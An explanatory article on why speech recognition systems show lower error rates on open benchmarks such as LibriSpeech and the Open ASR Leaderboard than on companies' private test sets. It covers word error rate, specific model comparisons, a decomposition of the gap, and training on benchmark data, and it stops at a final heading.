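# Why speech recognition systems score better on open benchmarks than on industry test sets

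## How speech recognition is scored, and the two kinds of test set

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. It produces video captions, transcripts of meetings and customer calls, and the text a voice assistant acts on. To measure its accuracy, developers run it on recordings that people have already transcribed and count the words that differ. These recordings come from two kinds of test set. An open benchmark has audio and transcripts that anyone can download, while an industry test set is private and built by a company from recordings like those its product handles. The same system often makes several times as many errors on the private recordings as on the open ones, which matters to anyone choosing a system from a public ranking.

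In most current systems, a neural network called an encoder converts sound into a series of numerical vectors, and a decoder turns the vectors into text. In an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, the decoder writes a piece of a word at a time, and each choice depends on both the audio and the text so far. In a newer design, developers attach a speech encoder to a large language model (LLM) already trained on a great deal of written text. Both kinds of decoder learn which words tend to follow which. This helps when the audio is unclear, but it can also lead a system to write a plausible word that nobody said.

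### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference transcript, the human-made text against which a program scores the output. The program first lines up the two texts so that the total number of errors is as small as possible. Suppose someone says "please move the meeting to friday at nine" and the system prints "please move meeting to friday at about five":

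| Reference | please | move | the | meeting | to | friday | at | – | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | move | – | meeting | to | friday | at | about | five |
| Error | | | D | | | | | I | S |

The reference has eight words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. The missing "the" and the wrong hour each count as one error, although only the wrong hour would make someone miss the meeting. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) describe the same problem with email addresses and account numbers in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

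WER can exceed 100%, so it should not be read as the share of words a system gets wrong. N counts only the words in the reference, but a system can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes thank you very much", the WER is 400%. WER passes 100% whenever the inserted words outnumber the correctly recognised ones. Weak models do exceed 100% on real test sets. On the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, the smallest version of Whisper averaged 145.7% over five Danish test sets in June 2026, and 283% on the hardest of them.

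For Chinese, Japanese and other scripts that do not put spaces between words, researchers use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters instead of words. Counting words in these scripts would first require a program to decide where each word ends, and two such programs can disagree. Some benchmarks also report CER for alphabetic languages, where it is usually lower than WER because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong but only one character. The small Whisper model's average CER on Danish was 99.1%. A 5% CER in Mandarin does not represent the same accuracy as a 5% WER in English.

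Both measures depend on the reference transcript, and transcribers follow different conventions. Some write down every "um" and repeated word, while others leave them out. VoxPopuli, a benchmark of parliamentary speech, uses "Mr." where the audiobook benchmark LibriSpeech uses "Mister", as Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird note in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. To keep such differences from counting as errors, the scorer passes the reference and the system's output through a normaliser, a program that removes differences of spelling, case and punctuation. For example, suppose the reference is "the color is red" and the output is "Um, the colour is red." A literal comparison counts three errors against the four-word reference: the added "Um,", the spelling "colour", and "red." with its full stop. A normaliser that strips punctuation, drops fillers and converts British spellings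 to American ones reduces the WER to zero. However, references still contain mistakes, and normalisers miss some harmless differences.

### Open benchmarks

Public test sets have steered speech recognition research for decades. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a series of them, which moved from small-vocabulary commands to newspaper text read aloud, then to broadcast news and finally to telephone conversation. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) made a well-known claim about telephone conversation in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Their test set had two portions: Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

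To measure the human error rate, the team added the recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch of audio that a commercial vendor was transcribing for Microsoft. One transcriber worked from scratch, and a second person listened and corrected the transcript. The professionals had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

So "parity" meant a lead of 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points over one vendor's ordinary weekly work. More careful humans would probably have done better, since Xiong and colleagues cite error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful multiple transcription of other telephone calls. The comparison between the two portions is more useful today, because the professionals' error rate nearly doubled on the more informal conversations. An error rate depends on the recordings as much as on the listener, so a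 claim of parity holds only for the kind of recording tested.

Six open benchmarks turn up again and again in current work:

| Benchmark | First release | Language | Source of the audio | Speaking style | Public training split from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2015 | English | Audiobooks | Read | Yes, about 960 hours |
| Common Voice | 2017 | Many | Volunteers recording themselves for Mozilla | Read | Yes |
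| AISHELL-1 | 2017 | Mandarin | 400 speakers recorded indoors | Read | Yes, about 150 hours |
| VoxPopuli | 2021 | European languages | European Parliament | Speeches | Yes |
| WenetSpeech | 2021 | Mandarin | YouTube and podcasts, with meetings for one test | Mostly spontaneous | Yes, about 10,000 hours |
| FLEURS | 2022 | 102 languages | Wikipedia sentences read aloud | Read | Yes, about 10 hours per language |

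Four of the six consist of people reading aloud, so the speech has few of the false starts and interruptions of ordinary talk. The last column matters at least as much. A model trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours has learned from volunteer narrators reading old books, transcribed according to one set of habits, and the test portion contains more of the same. Training on those hours is legitimate, since they were released for that purpose, but the resulting score is a weaker guide to how well the model would transcribe speech in a call centre.

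Mozilla also redraws Common Voice's training and test portions at random with each release, so a model trained on a later release may have trained on recordings from an earlier test set. Hugging Face's discussion *Drop Common Voice WER* gave this as the reason for removing the benchmark from a public average, which no longer includes it.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The average comes from the Open ASR Leaderboard, the ranking that developers of new models quote most often. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets, has run it since September 2023. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. By 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, with separate rankings for short English recordings, for long English recordings, and for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The cutoff between short and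 long is 30 seconds, the most audio that Whisper takes in at once.

People who cite "the leaderboard" nearly always mean the ranking for short English recordings. In March 2026 it rested on eight test sets:

- LibriSpeech "clean" (5.4 hours) and the noisier LibriSpeech "other" (5.1 hours)
- VoxPopuli (5 hours)
- TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks (3 hours)
- AMI, recorded meetings (9 hours)
- Earnings22, companies' earnings calls (a 5-hour subset)
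- SPGISpeech, financial meetings (100 hours)
- GigaSpeech, audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos (40 hours)

Hugging Face computes a WER for each set and takes the plain average of the eight, regardless of their length. The two LibriSpeech sets therefore make up a quarter of the final score with about 6% of the audio, while the 100 hours of SPGISpeech make up an eighth. A model's scores can also vary widely between sets. Transcribe, a model from the company Cohere, led in March with an average of 5.42%, but its WER was 1.25% on LibriSpeech clean and 10.86% on Earnings22.

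A developer enters a model by submitting evaluation scripts and self-reported scores. The leaderboard's maintainers check the scripts on their own hardware before they publish a result, and they test commercial systems through the same online interfaces that customers use. All the scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the evaluation of an open model. The maintainers are not entirely disinterested, since employees of NVIDIA, Mistral AI and OpenAI co-wrote the paper and all three companies have models in the ranking. NVIDIA alone has 18. Public scripts are a reasonable safeguard against favouritism in the scoring, but nobody can tell from them what a developer trained on, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out training on the test sets.

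Average WER for some of the leading systems, and for Whisper as a familiar point of comparison, stood as follows on 27 March 2026:

| System | Short English (%) | Five other European languages (%) | Long English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | – | 11.2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 3.23 | 8.34 |
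| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32 | 4.81 | 10.7 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 |

The tests in the five other languages consist entirely of read speech, whereas the English tests include meetings and earnings calls, so the lower figures in the middle column do not mean that these systems understand Italian better than English. The top ten systems in the short English ranking were within 0.63 percentage points of each other. The leading open models have similar designs, pairing an encoder with either a conventional decoder or an LLM. Parakeet uses a lighter decoder and gives up some accuracy for speed. It transcribes about 3,300 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for Cohere's model on the same hardware.

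By 22 May 2026 IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B had taken the lead with 5.33%, according to a copy of the ranking in Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked*. By late July newer models had lower error rates, among them ARK-ASR-3B with 5.04%, but that average covers only seven test sets because TED-LIUM had been dropped. TED-LIUM is one of the easier sets, so leaving it out raises every system's average error rate. Over the same seven sets Cohere's model would score 5.84%, which puts ARK-ASR-3B ahead by 0.8 points rather than the 0.38 between the published averages. TED-LIUM was also the only set in the ranking with a non-commercial licence, which the maintainers had counted on to discourage companies from training on it.

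Hugging Face has kept adding tests. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced two new accents in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. On 2 December, Hugging Face added Voice Code Bench, a set of 300 workplace recordings full of details such as file paths and phone numbers. Averages from different months are therefore comparable only if they cover the same test sets.

### Industry evaluation sets

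A company that sells or buys speech recognition usually wants to know how well a system works on its own recordings. A bank might collect a few hours of customer calls, and a maker of medical software might collect dictated notes. Such a test set is typically recorded through the product's microphones or telephone lines, and it includes the customers' accents and the names and account numbers that come up in the business. The transcripts follow the company's own rules. If the product has to produce clean notes, the transcribers leave out hesitations, and a system that prints every "um" will score worse unless the normaliser removes them.

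Companies keep these sets private for several reasons. The recordings contain customers' voices and often their personal details, which privacy law or a contract may forbid them to publish. A good collection of real calls is also expensive, and a competitor could train on it. Publishing the set would also make it unreliable as a test. Appen (2026), a company that sells speech data, says developers improve their position on a public ranking by training on the test sets, collecting training data that resembles them, or tuning a model for the average. Appen has a commercial interest in the value of private data, but Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) gives much the same reason for an optional private track, which the default average leaves out.

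Outsiders cannot listen to the recordings in a company's private test set, correct the transcripts or rerun the scoring, so they have to take the company's word that the set is fair. That is harder when the company also sells one of the systems being compared.

Private test sets are not always harder than open ones. AMI and Earnings22 are open and contain real meetings and business calls, while part of the leaderboard's private track is scripted speech read aloud. A system may do worse on a company's recordings than on LibriSpeech because its developers have not seen the test, because the speech is different, or both. The two scores alone are not enough to separate these effects. Separating them requires either unseen recordings of the same kind as the open benchmark or open recordings of the same kind as the company's.

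## How large the gap is, and when the ranking changes

When a company tests several speech recognisers on its own recordings, they usually all make more errors than they did on open benchmarks, and sometimes their ranking changes too. The higher error rates matter to a buyer who needs to know whether any system is accurate enough, since a product that works at 4% WER may be useless at 15%. They matter much less to a buyer who only wants the best system, because the leader of the public ranking is still the right choice unless the order changes.

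There is plenty of evidence that error rates generally rise on industry test sets, but less that the ranking of systems changes. In the two largest comparisons below, a single system accounts for most of the changes in ranking.

### Alibaba's tests of Fun-ASR and its rivals

*Fun-ASR Technical Report* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a recogniser built by Alibaba and compared it with other companies' systems on eight open test sets and five private ones. The open sets are AISHELL-1, AISHELL-2, the Chinese and English parts of FLEURS, the two LibriSpeech sets, and the meeting and web parts of WenetSpeech.

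The private comparison covers seven systems, three of them from Alibaba. Fun-ASR has 7.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), Fun-ASR-nano has 0.8 billion, and the older Paraformer v2 has 0.2 billion. The others are ByteDance's commercial system Seed-ASR, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio, Xiaohongshu's FireRedASR, and OpenAI's Whisper large v3. The table gives their error rates in per cent, ordered by their results on the open sets.

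| System | Eight open sets (mean) | In-house | "Fairfield" | Home | Complex background | English general | Five private sets (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-ASR | 3.60 | 6.66 | 4.66 | 5.17 | 11.29 | 14.22 | 8.40 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.79 | 9.02 | 10.95 | 23.79 | 15.56 | 18.12 | 15.49 |
| Seed-ASR | 3.83 | 7.20 | 4.59 | 8.08 | 12.90 | 15.65 | 9.68 |
| Fun-ASR-nano | 4.65 | 7.26 | 5.43 | 6.02 | 17.07 | 15.87 | 10.33 |
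| FireRedASR | 5.31 | 10.10 | 7.49 | 9.67 | 15.56 | 21.62 | 12.89 |
| Paraformer v2 | 6.23 | 8.11 | 9.55 | 6.87 | 15.19 | 19.48 | 11.84 |
| Whisper large v3 | 7.05 | 16.58 | 22.21 | 18.17 | 32.57 | 18.56 | 21.62 |

"Fairfield" is a mistake for "far-field", meaning speech that a microphone picks up from some metres away. Alibaba also printed Kimi-Audio's result on the open sets as 3.20 instead of 3.79. The eight scores in the same report average 3.79, and only that figure matches the overall average that Alibaba printed for Kimi-Audio.

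All seven systems do worse on the private sets than on the open sets. The mean error rate is 1.9 times as high for Paraformer v2 and 4.1 times as high for Kimi-Audio, and the median ratio for the seven systems is 2.4.

The order changes mainly because of Kimi-Audio, which drops from second place to sixth. It has a WER of 1.32% on LibriSpeech clean and an error rate of 0.71% on AISHELL-1, but 23.79% on recordings made in homes. The other six systems keep their order, except that FireRedASR and Paraformer v2 trade places. The rank correlation between the open and private columns, which would be 1 if the orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, is 0.61 with Kimi-Audio and 0.94 without it.

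Fun-ASR comes first in both columns, so choosing the leader on the open benchmarks would also have given the best system on the private sets. But Fun-ASR is not an open model. Someone who needed open weights and chose by the public figures would have picked Kimi-Audio, which had a higher error rate on the private recordings than both Fun-ASR-nano and the tiny Paraformer v2.

### How much weight these figures can bear

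Alibaba chose the private sets, and its own model has the lowest mean error rate on them. The three Alibaba systems also have the three smallest absolute increases from open to private sets, between 4.8 and 5.7 percentage points. They may be more robust, but they may also have been trained on recordings that resemble the private tests, made with the same products in similar rooms.

An and colleagues guarded against a narrower problem, test recordings appearing in the training data, by using only training data collected before 30 June 2025 and building one test from YouTube and Bilibili videos posted after that date. They do not identify which results come from those videos. The cut-off date keeps those recordings out of the training data, but a model can still benefit from years of similar audio. The best evidence that the private sets are not simply tailored to Alibaba's models comes from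 ByteDance's Seed-ASR, which has the second-lowest mean and beats Fun-ASR on far-field speech by 0.07 points.

The comparison also leaves out StepFun's Step-Audio 2, which has the lowest mean error rate on the eight open sets, 2.68%, and the lowest error rate on five of them. Alibaba gives no private results for it. Fun-ASR has the lowest error rate on only one open set, the Chinese part of FLEURS, so its first place in the table above depends on Step-Audio 2's absence.

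Alibaba does not give the number of recordings or speakers in any private set. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether Seed-ASR's lead of 0.07 points means anything, or whether Kimi-Audio's result in homes comes from thousands of people or a dozen. The report also contains several inconsistencies:

- The set called "English general" reappears in another table as "Accented", with the same results for Fun-ASR.
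- Fun-ASR's overall average is 7.60% in one table and 8.42% in another. The lower figure includes the open sets, while the higher one is close to the mean of the private sets alone.
- Kimi-Audio and FireRedASR have exactly the same error rate, 15.56%, on complex backgrounds. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.
- FireRedASR's eight open scores average 4.37%, not the 5.31% that Alibaba printed beside its private results.

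Another discrepancy affects Kimi-Audio's ranking. In a separate comparison of multilingual models, An and colleagues report a 36.42% error rate for it on a Chinese in-house set, compared with the 9.02% given above. Whisper's error rates in the two comparisons are 16.54% and 16.58%, so the recordings are probably the same or nearly so. Kimi-Audio's results therefore most likely differ because of how Alibaba ran the model or handled its output. If so, settings could also account for much of its 23.79% error rate on home recordings.

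The home recordings only partly explain Kimi-Audio's fall. Without them, its private mean would be 13.4%, almost level with Paraformer v2 and FireRedASR, and it would still rank fifth of seven. Alibaba later dropped that set. The revised results in FunASR's *Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano-2512* (2025), the model card of a related system, add tests of Chinese dialects, accents, song lyrics and hip-hop. Kimi-Audio ranks second of eight systems on the open sets and seventh overall, with an error rate of 71.94% on dialects compared with Fun-ASR's 15.21%. The card also advertises dialects, lyrics and rap as strengths of the Fun-ASR family, so the new tests are hardly neutral either.

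The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), by other Alibaba researchers, describes its internal results as consistent with the public benchmarks. On accented English, the model had the lowest error rate of the systems compared, and the larger of its two versions was best on every internal Mandarin test. Such agreement is weak evidence about rankings, because it mostly concerns whether the developer's own model stays first.

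The evidence for a general rise in errors is stronger, since the rise appears for every system in Alibaba's table, including the company's own. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it persisted in Fun-ASR's successor. The newer system's error rates on public tests run from 1.03% to 4.31% in Chinese and from 1.19% to 4.17% in English. On Alibaba's internal industrial sets, they were 8.03% and 11.78% when the system could wait for the end of each utterance.

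Good systems are now hard to tell apart on the public tests. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists error rates of 1.08% on AISHELL-1 and 2.19% on LibriSpeech other for the new version, compared with 1.03% and 2.24% for its predecessor.

### Hard recordings that anyone can download

A public test made from speech as hard as the speech in a company's own test can show how much of the gap comes from difficulty alone. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, built from YouTube videos. Anyone can download its 690 hours of speech, which include 20 hours for each of 14 languages and regional varieties of Arabic.

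Tu and colleagues first looked for channels whose descriptions, video titles and comments all pointed to the right language or region. From these they chose videos of spontaneous conversation and left out scripted or read speech. They preferred recent videos because existing models were less likely to have trained on them, and removed any longer than an hour so that a few speakers would not dominate. They kept recordings with background noise, distant microphones and occasional overlapping voices as long as a person could still make out the main speaker, and discarded those that were largely unintelligible.

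A professional annotation company then cut the audio into utterances, transcribed them and checked the transcripts. The company said the transcripts were more than 98% accurate. If that is right, transcript errors can explain only about two points of the error rates, which are far higher. Finally, the team removed mismatched transcripts and excluded utterances shorter than half a second from the scoring.

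Bian and colleagues tested six systems on GigaSpeechBench and on two sets of read speech, Common Voice and FLEURS. Five languages appear in all three: Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. The table gives each system's mean error rate over those five, with WER for Indonesian and Vietnamese and CER for the rest.

| System | Common Voice (%) | FLEURS (%) | GigaSpeechBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
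| Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR | 4.4 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| ByteDance Doubao-ASR | 4.6 | 5.2 | 19.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4.8 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| Tencent Cloud ASR | 7.6 | 12.7 | 24.6 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.6 | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5 | 4.5 | 23.2 |

Alibaba's new model makes about four times as many errors on GigaSpeechBench as on Common Voice. Both tests are public, yet this ratio is larger than most systems showed between open and private sets in the Fun-ASR comparison, so a wide gap can occur without private recordings. Harder speech may not explain the whole gap, because some models may have trained on Common Voice's public training data.

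The top three systems on Common Voice keep their order on GigaSpeechBench, and only two of the 15 pairs of systems change places. Between Common Voice and FLEURS, seven pairs change places. GPT-4o Transcribe is fifth on one and second on the other, although both are public collections of short sentences read aloud. A ranking can therefore change even between two public benchmarks that look similar.

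Tu and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eleven systems, using results for the same five languages on GigaSpeechBench and Common Voice. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 ranks first on both, with mean error rates of 17.8% on GigaSpeechBench and 7.4% on Common Voice. GPT-4o Transcribe ranks fourth on Common Voice, at 10.3%, but last on GigaSpeechBench, at 40.3%. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.58 for all eleven systems and 0.83 without GPT-4o Transcribe. As with Kimi-Audio, much of the change in ranking comes from one system that handles a certain kind of recording badly, while the others move a few places.

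These two comparisons are not independent of each other or of Alibaba. Ten of the people who built GigaSpeechBench work at Alibaba and also co-wrote the report on Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR. An Alibaba system, FunASR-Realtime, has the lowest error rate on six of the benchmark's seven East and Southeast Asian languages. The two comparisons also differ in scoring. Azure's mean error rate on Common Voice is 4.8% in one and 10.8% in the other, and half of the difference comes from Japanese, so error rates are best compared only within each study. Anyone, including OpenAI, can check the result for GPT-4o Transcribe because the recordings are public, but only Alibaba can check Kimi-Audio's result on home recordings.

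Some private sets are no harder than public ones. In the multilingual tests by An and colleagues, Whisper large v3 had a WER of 11.46% on Alibaba's private Vietnamese set. It did worse on two public Vietnamese sets, with 13.51% on Common Voice and 13.82% on GigaSpeech 2, a collection of YouTube speech. In Indonesian, the private set was the hardest at 23.19%, but GigaSpeech 2 was not far behind at 19.11%, while the read sentences of Common Voice gave 7.27%. A buyer without private recordings could have roughly predicted the private Indonesian result from GigaSpeech 2, but not from Common Voice.

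Researchers had found this before the present generation of models. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial recognisers on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, two kinds of insurance and telecommunications. Two professionals transcribed the calls. Most of the researchers worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology. For legal reasons, they neither released the recordings nor named the systems. For comparison, they ran the same systems on Switchboard and CallHome, the public telephone tests that Microsoft had used for its claim of human parity.

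| System | Switchboard, public (%) | CallHome, public (%) | Call centre, private (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR 1 | 11.62 | 17.69 | 17.9 |
| ASR 2 | 11.45 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| ASR 3 | 10.2 | 15.85 | 16.5 |

Error rates on the private calls were much higher than on Switchboard but only 0.2 to 0.65 points higher than on CallHome. The three systems ranked in the same order on CallHome as on the private calls. On Switchboard the top two swapped places, though only 0.17 points separated them. Szymański and colleagues were right to warn that published error rates were far too optimistic, but error rates on CallHome, a benchmark already about twenty years old, were close to those on the private calls.

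Much of the gap they complained of already existed on public benchmarks. The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, roughly half those of the commercial systems on the same recordings. The researchers offered two explanations. Academic teams usually gave their systems speech that people had already cut into segments, while the commercial systems received five-minute stretches and had to detect the speech themselves. Academic teams also tuned their systems' word-order predictions on the training portion of each benchmark, whereas a commercial system has to serve every customer. The published 9% on CallHome was 7.5 points lower than ASR 3's 16.5% on real calls, but nearly 7 of those points were already present on CallHome.

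The differences among types of call were larger. ASR 3 had a WER of 13.73% on one group of insurance calls and 20.95% on bookings, which are full of dates, places and prices. The booking department could have learned little about its own calls from an average over the whole call centre.

### A different mix of speech, or worse results on the same kind

Such averages become easier to interpret when the recordings carry labels for their conditions, such as quiet, noisy or far-field. Let w be the share of the reference words that falls in a given condition, and e the error rate within it. The overall WER is then the sum of w · e over all conditions. With B for the benchmark and D for deployment, meaning the speech a system meets in use, the gap between the two error rates is:

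gap = Σ (w_D − w_B) · e_B + Σ w_D · (e_D − e_B)

The first sum measures the effect of a different mix of speech, using the error rates from the benchmark. The second measures how much worse the system does in use on speech with the same label. Suppose a benchmark is mostly quiet and a company's recordings are half noisy:

| Condition | Share of benchmark | Error on benchmark | Share of company's speech | Error on company's speech |
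|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| Noisy | 10% | 12% | 50% | 16% |

The WER is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9% on the benchmark and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 16 = 10.5% on the company's recordings, a gap of 6.6 points. The different mix of conditions accounts for (0.5 − 0.9) × 3 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 12 = 3.6 points. Higher error rates within the two conditions account for the other 0.5 × (5 − 3) + 0.5 × (16 − 12) = 3.0 points.

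The company could have predicted the 3.6 points without transcribing anything, by estimating how much of its speech is noisy and reweighting the benchmark's published scores. To find the other 3.0 points, it has to transcribe a sample of its recordings and run the system on them. Those points may arise because the company's noise is louder than the benchmark's, its customers use unfamiliar names, or its transcripts contain more mistakes. A model trained on the benchmark's test recordings will also have an unusually low e_B, which widens the gap even if the company's speech is no harder.

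The split depends on how the conditions are labeled. If "noisy" means a café in the benchmark and a factory at the company, the difference between them appears as a worse result within one condition. If cafés and factories have separate labels, it counts as a different mix. The split also depends on which error rates and shares each sum uses. If the first sum used the error rates from deployment and the second used the benchmark's shares, the same example would give 4.4 and 2.2 points, so the two parts are a guide to where to look, not exact measurements.

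The formula also needs a benchmark error rate for every condition that occurs in use. Common Voice contains no conversations, so it can't provide an error rate for conversational speech. A company can sometimes take that figure from another open benchmark, such as the AMI meeting recordings. If no open set contains anything similar, the company has to make its own recordings.

### When one system overtakes another

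If every system lost the same number of points in use, the order would never change. It changes when one system has a lead on the speech in the benchmark and a larger or smaller disadvantage on some other kind, and the other kind is common enough. Kimi-Audio and Paraformer v2 make a clear case. On the open sets Kimi-Audio leads by 2.44 points, with 3.79% against 6.23%. On home recordings it trails by 16.92 points, with 23.79% against 6.87%. Suppose a company's speech consists of some words recorded in homes and others like those in the open sets:

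| Share of words from homes | Kimi-Audio (%) | Paraformer v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.79 | 6.23 |
| 5% | 4.79 | 6.26 |
| 13% | 6.39 | 6.31 |
| 30% | 9.79 | 6.42 |
| 100% | 23.79 | 6.87 |

The two systems perform equally well when home speech makes up 12.6% of the total. This is Kimi-Audio's lead on dictated text divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit on home speech, or 2.44 / (2.44 + 16.92). Using the misprinted 3.20% for Kimi-Audio would give 15%. Kimi-Audio is the better choice for a company that transcribes mostly dictated text, and the much smaller model is the better choice for one that makes smart speakers.

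The exact threshold is not very reliable because Alibaba's figures are in doubt. If Kimi-Audio's true error rate in homes were half the reported rate, home speech would have to make up about a third of the words before Paraformer v2 led. The formula is more useful for identifying leads that a small change in the mix of speech would erase. Leads at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard are much smaller than Kimi-Audio's, and a 0.3-point lead disappears once 9% of the words come from a condition in which the leader trails by 3 points.

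A Turkish case from outside Alibaba has a more neutral evaluator, a community leaderboard whose maintainer runs every model himself with the same software. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, trained a version of Whisper further on 997 hours of Turkish and entered it in the leaderboard. It came first on MediaSpeech, a public set of speech from media channels on YouTube, with a WER of 9.02%, compared with 11.93% for the best unmodified model, Whisper large v3. On about 18 hours of noisy recordings that the maintainer keeps private, large v3 led with 11.35% and the new model came fourth with 12.82%, behind the version of Whisper that Gündüz had started from.

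The result reflects poorly on the public winner, as Gündüz presents it, but it does not make large v3 the better choice for everyone. The public winner leads by 2.91 points on MediaSpeech and trails by 1.47 on the noisy set, so large v3 does better overall only when more than about two thirds of the words resemble the noisy recordings. A broadcaster would still do well to pick the public winner. On the leaderboard's other private set, eight hours of medical speech, the two models were 0.02 points apart, too little to affect the choice. Both had error rates of about 6% on it, well below their rates on the public media recordings.

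Gündüz then compared 18 systems on a public benchmark of his own, first on MediaSpeech and then on read sentences with added noise and lossy compression. The rank correlation was 0.94, but the leader on MediaSpeech fell to fifth place and the unmodified large v3 rose to second. A correlation over a whole table can stay high because the weak systems are far behind on any test, while the few at the top are close enough to change places. A buyer therefore learns more from the size of each lead and the recordings used to measure it than from the correlation between two rankings. Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard displays how far each system moves when a user adds the private sets to the average.

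## Models fitted to the public test sets

A model may do well on a benchmark because its developers adapted it to that benchmark, on purpose or by accident, in ways that help little with other recordings. They may train it on the benchmark's own training split, whose recordings closely resemble the test recordings, or choose the version with the best test score. The model can also learn the transcription conventions of a particular dataset. Sometimes the test sentences or recordings themselves end up in the training data.

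Contamination is the presence of test audio or transcripts in a model's training data. Benchmark optimisation is a gain in score that comes from learning patterns specific to one benchmark rather than from better transcription. Either can occur without the other. A model trained on the test sentences may score no better, while a model that was never trained on a test recording can still learn from the training split that a benchmark leaves out "thank you". Removing the test items from the training data would end the contamination but not the use of such patterns.

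### Training on recordings like those in the test

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook model that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech's training split. OpenAI trained Whisper on a much broader mix of audio and used none of the benchmarks' training splits. The table gives both models' WER on some of the test sets.

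| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 (%) | Whisper large v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech other | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TED-LIUM | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| FLEURS, English | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| VoxPopuli, English | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Switchboard | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| CallHome | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Mean of all 13 sets except LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 perform equally well on LibriSpeech clean, but wav2vec 2.0 makes more than twice as many errors on average on the other test sets. On LibriSpeech other, which also consists of audiobooks, Whisper makes only 16% fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0, compared with 46% to 75% fewer on the remaining 12 sets. Even the smallest Whisper model, with a word error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech clean, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other sets.

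Models trained on LibriSpeech equalled or beat a human transcriber on LibriSpeech but made about twice as many errors as the same person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues explained that the models had trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech, whereas the person had never practised on it, so the test measured different abilities in the models and the person.

The comparison imperfectly measures how much training on a benchmark's training split helps. The two models differ in design and in the amount and source of their training data, and wav2vec 2.0 ran without the separate language model that is often used with it. OpenAI also developed the normaliser by looking for harmless differences that had been scored as Whisper's errors, and Radford and colleagues warn that it may favour Whisper's style. Still, the normaliser is unlikely to explain why errors more than double.

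In a comparison on several European languages, Whisper had a lower WER than Google's mSLAM on Multilingual LibriSpeech (7.3% against 9.7%) but a higher one on VoxPopuli (13.6% against 9.1%). Radford and colleagues suspected that rival models did better on VoxPopuli because their training data included recordings from it. VoxPopuli's training split has about ten times as many transcribed hours per language as that of Multilingual LibriSpeech.

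Training data can include speakers who are also in the test set. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They considered this the test's biggest problem because their models were very good at memorising the speech patterns of people in the training data.

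IBM's system had a WER of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. The best of three professional transcribers had 5.1% and 6.8% after a colleague checked the work, and the CallHome figure was far below Microsoft's earlier estimate of 11.3% for human error. The transcriber's error rate was 1.7 points higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the system's was 4.8 points higher. If 1.7 points reflect how much harder CallHome is to understand, about three more come from the system's dependence on familiar material. That material includes more than familiar voices. Nearly all of the 1,975 hours of training audio were Switchboard-style conversations and only 15 hours came from CallHome, so the system also had little practice with the casual way friends and relatives talk.

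### Choosing a model by its test score

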